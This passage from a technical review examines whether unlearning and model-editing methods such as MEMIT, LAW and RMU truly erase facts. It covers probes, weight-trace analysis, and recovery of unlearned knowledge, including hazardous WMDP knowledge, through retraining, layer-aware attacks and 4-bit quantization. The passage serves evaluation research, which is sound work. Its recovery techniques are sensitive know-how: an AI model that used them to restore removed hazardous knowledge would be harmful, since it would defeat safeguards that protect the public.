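Because a probe learns which direction in the model's activations to use, it can find information that the logit lens misses, but its results are also easier to misread.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an edited model still contains the developer of each of 1,000 products. They record the residual stream for each product's prompt and train a classifier to predict the developer from it. Even if the classifier gets all 1,000 right, this doesn't show that the model still contains those facts. The residual stream identifies the product, so the classifier can learn each product's developer from the training labels. It would do just as well on a model that has no information about the developers.

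Testing the probe on facts it wasn't trained on prevents this. The test works for the athletes studied by Guo and colleagues, because a probe trained to detect "plays basketball" can be tested on a new player. It works badly for most triplets, because training a probe to detect "OpenAI" doesn't help it detect "Microsoft". A probe might also pick up clues in the subjects' names, so researchers should train the same kind of probe on a model that never learned the facts, and on shuffled labels.

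With all these controls, a high score shows that the information is present. It doesn't show that the model uses it.

### A probe for memorised text after MEMIT

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, avoid the problem of varied answers by asking only whether the model has memorised each text. They train a probe on several memorised texts and matching controls, then test it on a memorised text and a control that were both left out of training. The probe can succeed only by using something that memorised texts have in common.

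The test of MEMIT used a tiny transformer with four layers and 810,496 parameters, which processes text one character at a time. The transformer had memorised the continuations of nine openings, and nine other openings served as controls. The table compares the MEMIT-edited model with several other versions. The last column gives the probe's accuracy at the layer where it did best, and chance is 0.5.

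| Model | Probability of the memorised continuation | Perplexity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.978 | 1.403 | 1.000 |
| After MEMIT | 0.000084 | 1.901 | 1.000 |
| Never memorised the texts | 0.0000072 | 1.404 | 0.661 |
| Original, retrained to imitate the model above | 0.000026 | 1.405 | 0.922 |

MEMIT cut recall by about four orders of magnitude, but the probe's accuracy stayed perfect. The paper labels the recall probabilities as minimums. If that means the lowest of the nine, MEMIT may have suppressed some of the other continuations less. The most useful control is the model that never memorised the texts. It trained on the same openings with a new random continuation each time, and the probe did only slightly better than chance on it. The probe's perfect score after MEMIT therefore reflects memorisation and can't be explained by the wording of the openings alone.

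The imitation result is more surprising because the probe still classified 92% of cases correctly, even though this model's outputs were almost the same as those of the model that never memorised anything. Comparing its outputs with those of a perfectly retrained model would not have revealed the difference.

The probe can detect a successful deletion. In a similar testbed, Rupa and Andy erased the initial vectors of the characters in the secret. Recall collapsed, and the probe's accuracy fell to exactly 0.5. In the MEMIT model, they could lower the probe's accuracy to 0.656 by removing 30 directions from the residual stream at every layer, but perplexity rose to 8.67.

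The probe detects that the model has memorised a text, but it doesn't read out the continuation. MEMIT might have deleted the continuation and left only a trace of the opening being familiar, much as a person can recognise the first line of a poem without remembering the second.

Another experiment suggests that recognition and recall are partly separate. In Pythia-70M, a small pre-trained model, Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the residual stream at one layer. The signal they measured fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer, but the model still recited the memorised texts with almost the same confidence. A surviving trace is therefore evidence that an edit was incomplete, but weaker evidence that anyone could recover the deleted text.

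Their controls in pre-trained models are unusually careful. For each memorised text, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, they wrote two paraphrases that the model hadn't memorised. They measured how accurately a probe could tell memorised texts from paraphrases, then subtracted its accuracy at telling the two sets of paraphrases apart. The difference averaged 0.323 across the layers of Pythia-70M. It was still 0.188 in a version of the model with random weights, so more than half of the average effect doesn't require training. In the last layer, however, the difference was about zero in the random model and 0.241 in the trained one.

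Rupa and Andy ran MEMIT only on the tiny model, and the memorised material was verbatim text rather than triplets that a user could ask about in many ways. They also found that a probe trained on texts Pythia-70M had memorised naturally performed at chance on a secret added by fine-tuning. Inserted memories may therefore look quite different inside a model from those it acquired in pre-training, which are the ones LAW is meant to remove.

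### Why a score below chance isn't good news

If a yes-or-no probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 10% after an edit, the information can still be read, because reversing the probe's answers makes it right 90% of the time. Subtracting the ChatGPT fact twice would reverse the answers of a probe trained before the edit, since $(-2,\,-1)$ points in exactly the opposite direction to the value the probe had learned.

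Rupa and Andy ran into the problem with their own unlearning method, which trains a model until the probe's direction no longer separates memorised texts from controls. A new probe at the deepest layer of Pythia-70M then scored 0.000. They recommend reporting

$$\max(a,\,1-a)$$

where $a$ is the raw accuracy, which turns 0.000 into 1.000. The correction also changes what counts as chance. With only seven texts, a useless probe averages 0.656 after it, so a corrected score of 0.65 would mean nothing.

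A score below chance can also arise without any shared trace. In a small example (not from the paper), there are three pairs of texts, and the memorised text differs from its control by $1$, $1$ and $-2$ along some direction. These differences have no consistent sign and add up to zero. A simple probe that trains on two pairs and predicts that the third difference will have the same sign as their average is wrong every time. It predicts a positive difference after training on $1$ and $1$, when the third is $-2$, and a negative one after training on $1$ and $-2$, when the third is $1$.

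An unlearning method that pushes the average difference towards zero could produce this pattern by construction. Reversing the probe's answers would give a perfect score on these three pairs, but wouldn't help with a new text. A score far below chance therefore doesn't show by itself whether the fact is still in the model, but it is a reason to test the probe on more texts.

### Stored values and how the model activates them

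The lens and the probe show what a model computes for a particular prompt, but researchers can also examine the weights directly. Each column of $W_{out}$ belongs to one neuron, and multiplying that column by the final matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, used this method to look for columns that encode a single concept. One column in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B promotes tokens such as "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". They kept a column only if adding noise to it damaged answers about its concept and left answers about other concepts mostly intact. This left 285 concepts across Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The study appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025 as *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*.

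They then applied several unlearning methods and checked whether the columns had changed. The table shows how much each column's list of top tokens overlapped with its original list, where 1 means the lists were identical.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Fine-tuning only the MLP output matrices | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MEMIT, new answer "dummy" | 0.73 | 0.78 |
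| MEMIT, evening out the lens's scores | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Damaging the concept's column directly | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Fine-tuning made the models much worse at answering questions about the concepts but left the columns almost untouched. This was true even when training could change only the MLP output matrices ($W_{out}$), as in LAW. Editing only $W_{out}$ therefore doesn't guarantee erasing what it stores.

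MEMIT changed the columns more, but roughly three quarters to nine tenths of each column's top tokens stayed on its list. This overlap is calculated for one neuron's column at a time, and tiny changes to many columns can add up to a large change in the matrix's output, so a high overlap doesn't necessarily mean that MEMIT mostly failed.

Suppose that a key activates all $n$ neurons equally, so that each entry is $1/\sqrt{n}$. An edit of the form $\Delta=ak^T$ changes the output for that key by the full vector $a$, but changes each column by only $a/\sqrt{n}$. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, so each column would move by less than 1% of the length of $a$. Real keys activate the neurons less evenly, but the example shows that an edit can completely change the output while leaving the columns nearly intact.

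Results on attacks are more favourable to MEMIT. Hong and colleagues tried prompts designed to get around the unlearning, and most activated the concept columns more strongly than ordinary questions did. For the same amount of harm to other knowledge, MEMIT and direct damage to the column resisted these prompts better than fine-tuning did. This is some of the best evidence that editing MLP output matrices does more than stop a model from giving the answer.

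In the same study, damaging a concept's column reduced performance on questions about that concept by 50% to 70%, so the rest of the model still supported a good part of the answers. The researchers searched only the MLP layers and chose concepts that each had a clear column of their own.

If fine-tuning leaves the columns alone, what does it change? Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, took models that two fine-tuning methods had made forget well-known concepts, and put back parts of the original model five layers at a time. They measured recovery as

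$$1-\frac{\text{error after restoring a part}}{\text{error before restoring it}},$$

where the error is the squared difference between the scores the model gives to possible next tokens and those of the original model. A result of 1 means that the original behaviour has returned completely.

Restoring the original output matrices recovered less than 0.001. Restoring the outputs of attention layers recovered more than 0.3 in one model and 0.4 in the other, and restoring the neuron activations in the last two or three MLP layers recovered at least 0.8. Restoring both recovered over 0.9. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how strongly the model activated the stored values but left the values themselves much the same.

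Activations copied from the original model also carry information about the original answer, particularly in the last few layers. The high recovery shows that the old columns still work if they receive the old activations, but not that the unlearned model could produce those activations itself.

### Why changing $W_{out}$ still isn't proof

LAW changes only the output matrices, so restoring the original matrices would recover all of the original behaviour. Fine-tuning differs from LAW in this respect, which Hong and colleagues examined.

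The restoration test would therefore give LAW a score of 1 where fine-tuning scored almost zero. The score would be the same whether LAW had deleted a fact's value, reversed its sign or added something to outweigh it. The test shows which weights an unlearning method changed, and we already know that LAW changes only MLP weights.

Whatever LAW does to the edited matrices, other parts of the model keep what they held:

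- Layers below the edited band are unaffected, so a probe or logit lens applied to the state that enters the first edited MLP layer must give the same result as in the original model, for every prompt.
- Attention heads keep any links between subjects and answers in their own weights.
- MLP layers above the band receive different inputs, but their weights are the same. If one of them holds a second copy of a fact, a different prompt could still activate it.

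How much of this matters depends on where each fact is. If the state below the edited layers contains nothing about OpenAI, leaving it unchanged is harmless. If LAW edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, as MEMIT does, only three layers lie entirely below the edited ones, and the model has probably added few of most subjects' associations by that point. The unchanged attention heads and the 19 MLP layers above the edited ones seem a bigger concern.

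Patil and colleagues' results also suggest that successive elimination could drop many facts too early, because a fact can still be readable in the middle layers after it disappears from the model's answers.

Wang and colleagues leave more thorough washing to future work. Testing directly how thorough it is now would be fairly easy, because they washed facts from zsRE and CounterFactual out of GPT-J, the same model and datasets that Patil and colleagues used. Someone could apply the logit lens to the washed model at both "ChatGPT" and "by", and compare the results with those after plain MEMIT.

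Wiki-Latest, LAW's largest dataset, contains 291,854 facts that GPT-J couldn't state before any edit, and these can serve as a rough control for lucky guesses. If the lens found the right answer among 20 candidates about as often for these facts as for the washed ones, that would be good evidence that LAW had removed whatever the lens can detect. A much higher rate for the washed facts would show that LAW had only suppressed many of them.

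## Can further training or compression bring the fact back?

Further training or compression can often bring a fact back, at least after gradient-based unlearning. Training a model on some of the forgotten facts can restore most of its accuracy on the others, and storing its weights at lower precision can bring back deleted text without any training. There is much less evidence about edits to MLP output matrices, so LAW might prevent recovery better or worse than the methods tested so far.

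### Training on one half and testing the other

Suppose LAW has washed 1,000 facts about who developed which product. A researcher briefly trains the washed model on half of them, such as who developed Windows, and then tests it on the other half, such as who developed ChatGPT. Knowing who developed Windows doesn't reveal who developed ChatGPT, so if the model answers "OpenAI" again and nothing else in the training data hinted at it, the answer was still in the weights.

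Training on one fact can revive another if unlearning disturbed both in the same way. As an illustration (not from any of the papers), suppose the ChatGPT key is $(0.6,\,0.8)$ with value $(2,\,1)$, and the Windows key is $(0.8,\,0.6)$ with value $(-1,\,3)$. One edit shifts both outputs by $(-3,\,-3)$, so the ChatGPT key returns $(-1,\,-2)$. A different edit deletes both values, so each key returns $(0,\,0)$.

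Now retrain the matrix on Windows alone, with the smallest change that makes its key return $(-1,\,3)$ again. The two keys have a dot product of 0.96, so the ChatGPT output receives 96% of the same correction:

$$\text{after the shift: } (-1,-2)+0.96\,(3,3)=(1.88,\,0.88),$$
$$\text{after the deletion: } (0,0)+0.96\,(-1,3)=(-0.96,\,2.88).$$

In the first case, "OpenAI" is almost fully restored. In the second, the ChatGPT key returns something close to "Microsoft" because nothing about OpenAI was left to restore.

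If the keys were at right angles, training on Windows wouldn't change the ChatGPT output at all, and the test wouldn't detect that the first edit had suppressed the fact. So a fact's return is stronger evidence of suppression than its failure to return is of erasure.

The most important control is a model that never knew the facts. After the same training as the unlearned model, its accuracy on the held-out half should stay at the level of guessing. The original model should also get this training, to show how high the score could go. Researchers need to remove overlaps between the halves and try several learning rates, since too little or too much training can hide a recovery.

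### Facts from pre-training

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B. They trained on 628 of the forgotten facts and tested on another 157. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed.

They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which applies a reversed objective to the forget set and ordinary training to other text. To check that any forgetting went beyond one format, they unlearned from plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their main results cover only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other data. They measured

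$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

The rate was at least 88% for every method on the pre-trained facts. That slightly overstates how much came back, because guessing among four options gives 25%. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which restores a little over 80% of the original margin above chance.

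Nobody has a copy of Llama 3 that lacks exactly these facts, so the result depends on the two halves of the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger could run the full control only on invented birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones.

The birthdays were also easier to unlearn. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, and so was accuracy, which was barely higher than in the control. After RMU, most of the birthdays came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts, such as those in TOFU, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

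Whether the halves are independent strongly affects the result. An earlier version of the birthday list accidentally included a few names twice, with different dates, and the facts did seem to return when Deeb and Roger used it. After they removed the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

Another of their experiments sets up a situation close to the main worry about LAW, that facts may survive in layers it doesn't edit. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others was still 82%. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the held-out ones back up to 83%. This retraining test can therefore detect facts that survive in untouched layers.

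### Related text and similar sentences

Retraining can bring a fact back even when the data come from outside the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. In one experiment, they made a model forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, then trained it on questions about those authors, leaving out one book title per author. After light unlearning, the missing titles came back more than 70% of the time. They were harder to recover after heavier unlearning.

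Gradient-ascent unlearning lowered the quality of a model's answers to WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge to 1.27 out of 10. Training the model afterwards on general public information that didn't contain the answers raised the score to 6.2, close to the original level.

An experiment with lists of first names suggests that retraining brings a fact back more reliably if the model saw it often before unlearning. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark", made it forget the lists, and then retrained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony". "Mark" returned in every test after the longest retraining if the pair had occurred seven times, but never returned if it had occurred only once. Some trace of a weakly learned fact may therefore remain even if retraining fails to bring it back.

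In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that when retraining brings back forgotten facts, the sentence form of the retraining text often matters more than its topic. They made Llama-2-7b-chat forget the names of TOFU authors, then retrained it on different sets of questions. After 50 steps of gradient-ascent unlearning, retraining on other questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, while retraining on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same wording soon brought the forgotten names back.

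The names seem to have returned because unlearning mostly suppressed the standard opening of the answer, "The full name of the author is", and affected the names themselves less. Once training on similar questions had restored the opening, the model gave the names again. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, no names returned after the same 50 steps of unlearning, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

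The topic of the text used for further training may matter in some tests. Yoon and colleagues found that training on meaningless filler text revived Harry Potter knowledge about as well as training on related text did. But when Hu and colleagues trained on gibberish and tested on WMDP, multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 25%, compared with 48% after training on relevant text.

LAW may avoid the problem with standard openings because its prompts stop just before the object, leaving no opening to suppress. But prompts such as "ChatGPT is developed by" and "Windows is developed by" probably have similar keys at "by", as in the small calculation. A relearning test of LAW should therefore include retraining on other facts with the same relation.

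### Is the model just learning quickly?

Language models learn fast, so a fact that returns after a little training may be newly learned if the training data contain it or make it easy to infer. New learning doesn't explain the missing book titles, because Hu and colleagues trained the original Phi-1.5, which had never seen TOFU, on the same data, and it produced none of the titles. In a similar control for passages from a Harry Potter novel, overlap with the real text went from 0.145 to 0.141. These controls don't cover the WMDP result, since the original models already had that knowledge.

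The difference between unlearning data and never training on it is even clearer in image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) took classifiers that had unlearned some images and retrained them only on the images they were supposed to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while a classifier trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50%.

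A model that was never trained on the facts is also a better standard than a fixed threshold. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained small language models on invented facts, and trained matching models without the facts to be forgotten. One of their tests retrains a model on the forget set and checks whether its other behaviour returns to what it was before unlearning. Even the matching models met the fixed threshold in only 7 of 45 cases, so failing this test is weak evidence by itself that unlearning failed.

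The study also shows that a model can appear to have forgotten facts before it has. Some unlearned models closely matched models that were never taught the facts when tested on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, the unlearned models' loss on those facts was still 2.82 nats lower, which corresponds to assigning them about 17 times the probability.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

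Stronger unlearning can prevent recovery, but it may do so by destroying the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it also ruins other abilities. Xu, Yue and colleagues gave Yi-6B 100 successive unlearning requests, using gradient ascent on paper abstracts and computer code, then retrained it on everything it was meant to forget. The table shows accuracy in percent for two learning rates.

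| Learning rate | Data | Before | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | To forget | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| | To keep | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | To forget | 78.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| | To keep | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

At the lower rate, almost everything came back. The first row is weak evidence of suppression because the model was retrained on the same data it was tested on. The second row is stronger evidence because the retraining did not include the data to keep. At the higher rate, nothing came back, but the model was useless.

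Ideally, forgetting would be irreversible and leave the rest of the model intact. Xu and colleagues came closest to this with the weight-selection method WAGLE. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after retraining on unrelated data. But accuracy on the data the model was meant to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. Retraining on unrelated data is also a gentler test than retraining on the forget set. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

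Xu and colleagues conclude that localized updates often produce superficial forgetting, which would count against LAW. But their main experiments varied the learning rate and the number of requests, not the location of the update, and their best result came from a method that selects which weights to update. They support the claim about location mainly with a theoretical account of how changes in many layers compound.

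### Relearning after edits to MLP layers

Deeb and Roger, Hu, Yoon and Xu all tested gradient-based methods. Of these, RMU is the closest to LAW, but it scrambles the model's internal states instead of rewriting stored pairs.

When Hu and colleagues tested RMU on WMDP, retraining raised multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%, but raised the quality of written answers only from 1.9 to 2.2 out of 10. An attack that used knowledge of which layer RMU had changed raised the written-answer score to 4.8. Anyone with both the original and the washed weights could compare them to find the matrices LAW edited, but the original weights already contain the facts. An attacker with only the washed model might guess the layers from the published method.

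LACUNA's test of AlphaEdit provides the most direct evidence on output matrices. Many email addresses leaked after further training, but the edit had deleted little to begin with. Guo and colleagues' experiments give somewhat more support for MLP layers, since few held-out facts returned after gradient training confined to those layers.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights helped predict resistance to relearning. If that holds for language models, LAW could be at a disadvantage because it changes only a few matrices, unless the changes are large. Deeb and Roger's method would suit a direct test of relearning on GPT-J. The washed facts would be split by subject into a training half and a test half, with no object appearing in both. Facts that GPT-J never learned could again serve as a rough control.

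### Rounding the weights

Companies often compress models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A simple version rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $s$. For a group of weights stored with $N$ bits,

$$s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight is 200, the quantization step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 10. With 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 9.4, so most of the change survives.

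*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods based on gradient ascent and NPO. The methods that also protected other knowledge left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after the model's weights were rounded to 4 bits. The table shows how closely models reproduced passages from the Harry Potter novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

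| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping other outputs close to the original | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on data to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, with training on data to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Rounding involves no training on the novels, so new learning can't explain this result. Rounding also left the score of the model trained without the novels about the same. Recovery varied between methods, and in one case the 4-bit score was not far above that of the model trained without the novels.

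Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small weight changes, which result from the low learning rates that unlearning methods use to protect the model. Larger updates to selected parts of the model largely prevented the recovery. For NPO, they reduced the score after 4-bit compression from 66.0 to 0.0. But with one version of gradient ascent, they also cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1% to 0.2%.

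Surviving compression isn't proof of removal either. Xu and colleagues found that quantization failed to restore badly damaged models that recovered after retraining.

### Would LAW's edit survive rounding?

LAW's $\beta$ doesn't answer this, because it limits the total disturbance to ordinary text and not the size of individual weight changes. Take the earlier example with

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \beta=0.1,$$

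and suppose the layer has a single output, so that the matrix has just two weights. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the changes to them, the limit is $10d_1^2+2d_2^2\le1.2$. LAW could change the first weight alone by up to 0.35, or the second alone by up to 0.77.

With a rounding step of 0.7, a change of 0.77 always moves the weight to a different level. A change of 0.35 does so only about half the time, assuming the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels. The same $\beta$ can therefore allow both an edit that survives rounding and one that rounding removes. LAW's objective favours directions that ordinary text rarely uses. The limit allows larger changes in those directions, which should help LAW's edits survive.

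An edit can survive rounding even when most of its individual weight changes do not. Each row of an output matrix in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 weights. Suppose an edit changes every weight in a row by 1% of the rounding step, and all the changes push the output for one washed key in the same direction. Rounding erases most of these changes, but about 64 weights are close enough to a rounding boundary to move by a full step. If the key activates all the neurons equally, those 64 moves have the same total effect as the original 6,400 changes, give or take about an eighth.

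This is more optimistic than Zhang and colleagues' results for gradient-based unlearning. Those updates may be smaller relative to the rounding step, or their effects may add up less consistently for any one key. LAW builds on MEMIT edits, which are designed to line up with particular keys, so they might survive compression better. This would be easy to test. With simple rounding, the compressed versions of the original and washed models can differ only in the matrices LAW edited, so a researcher could count the changed entries and then test both models on the washed facts.
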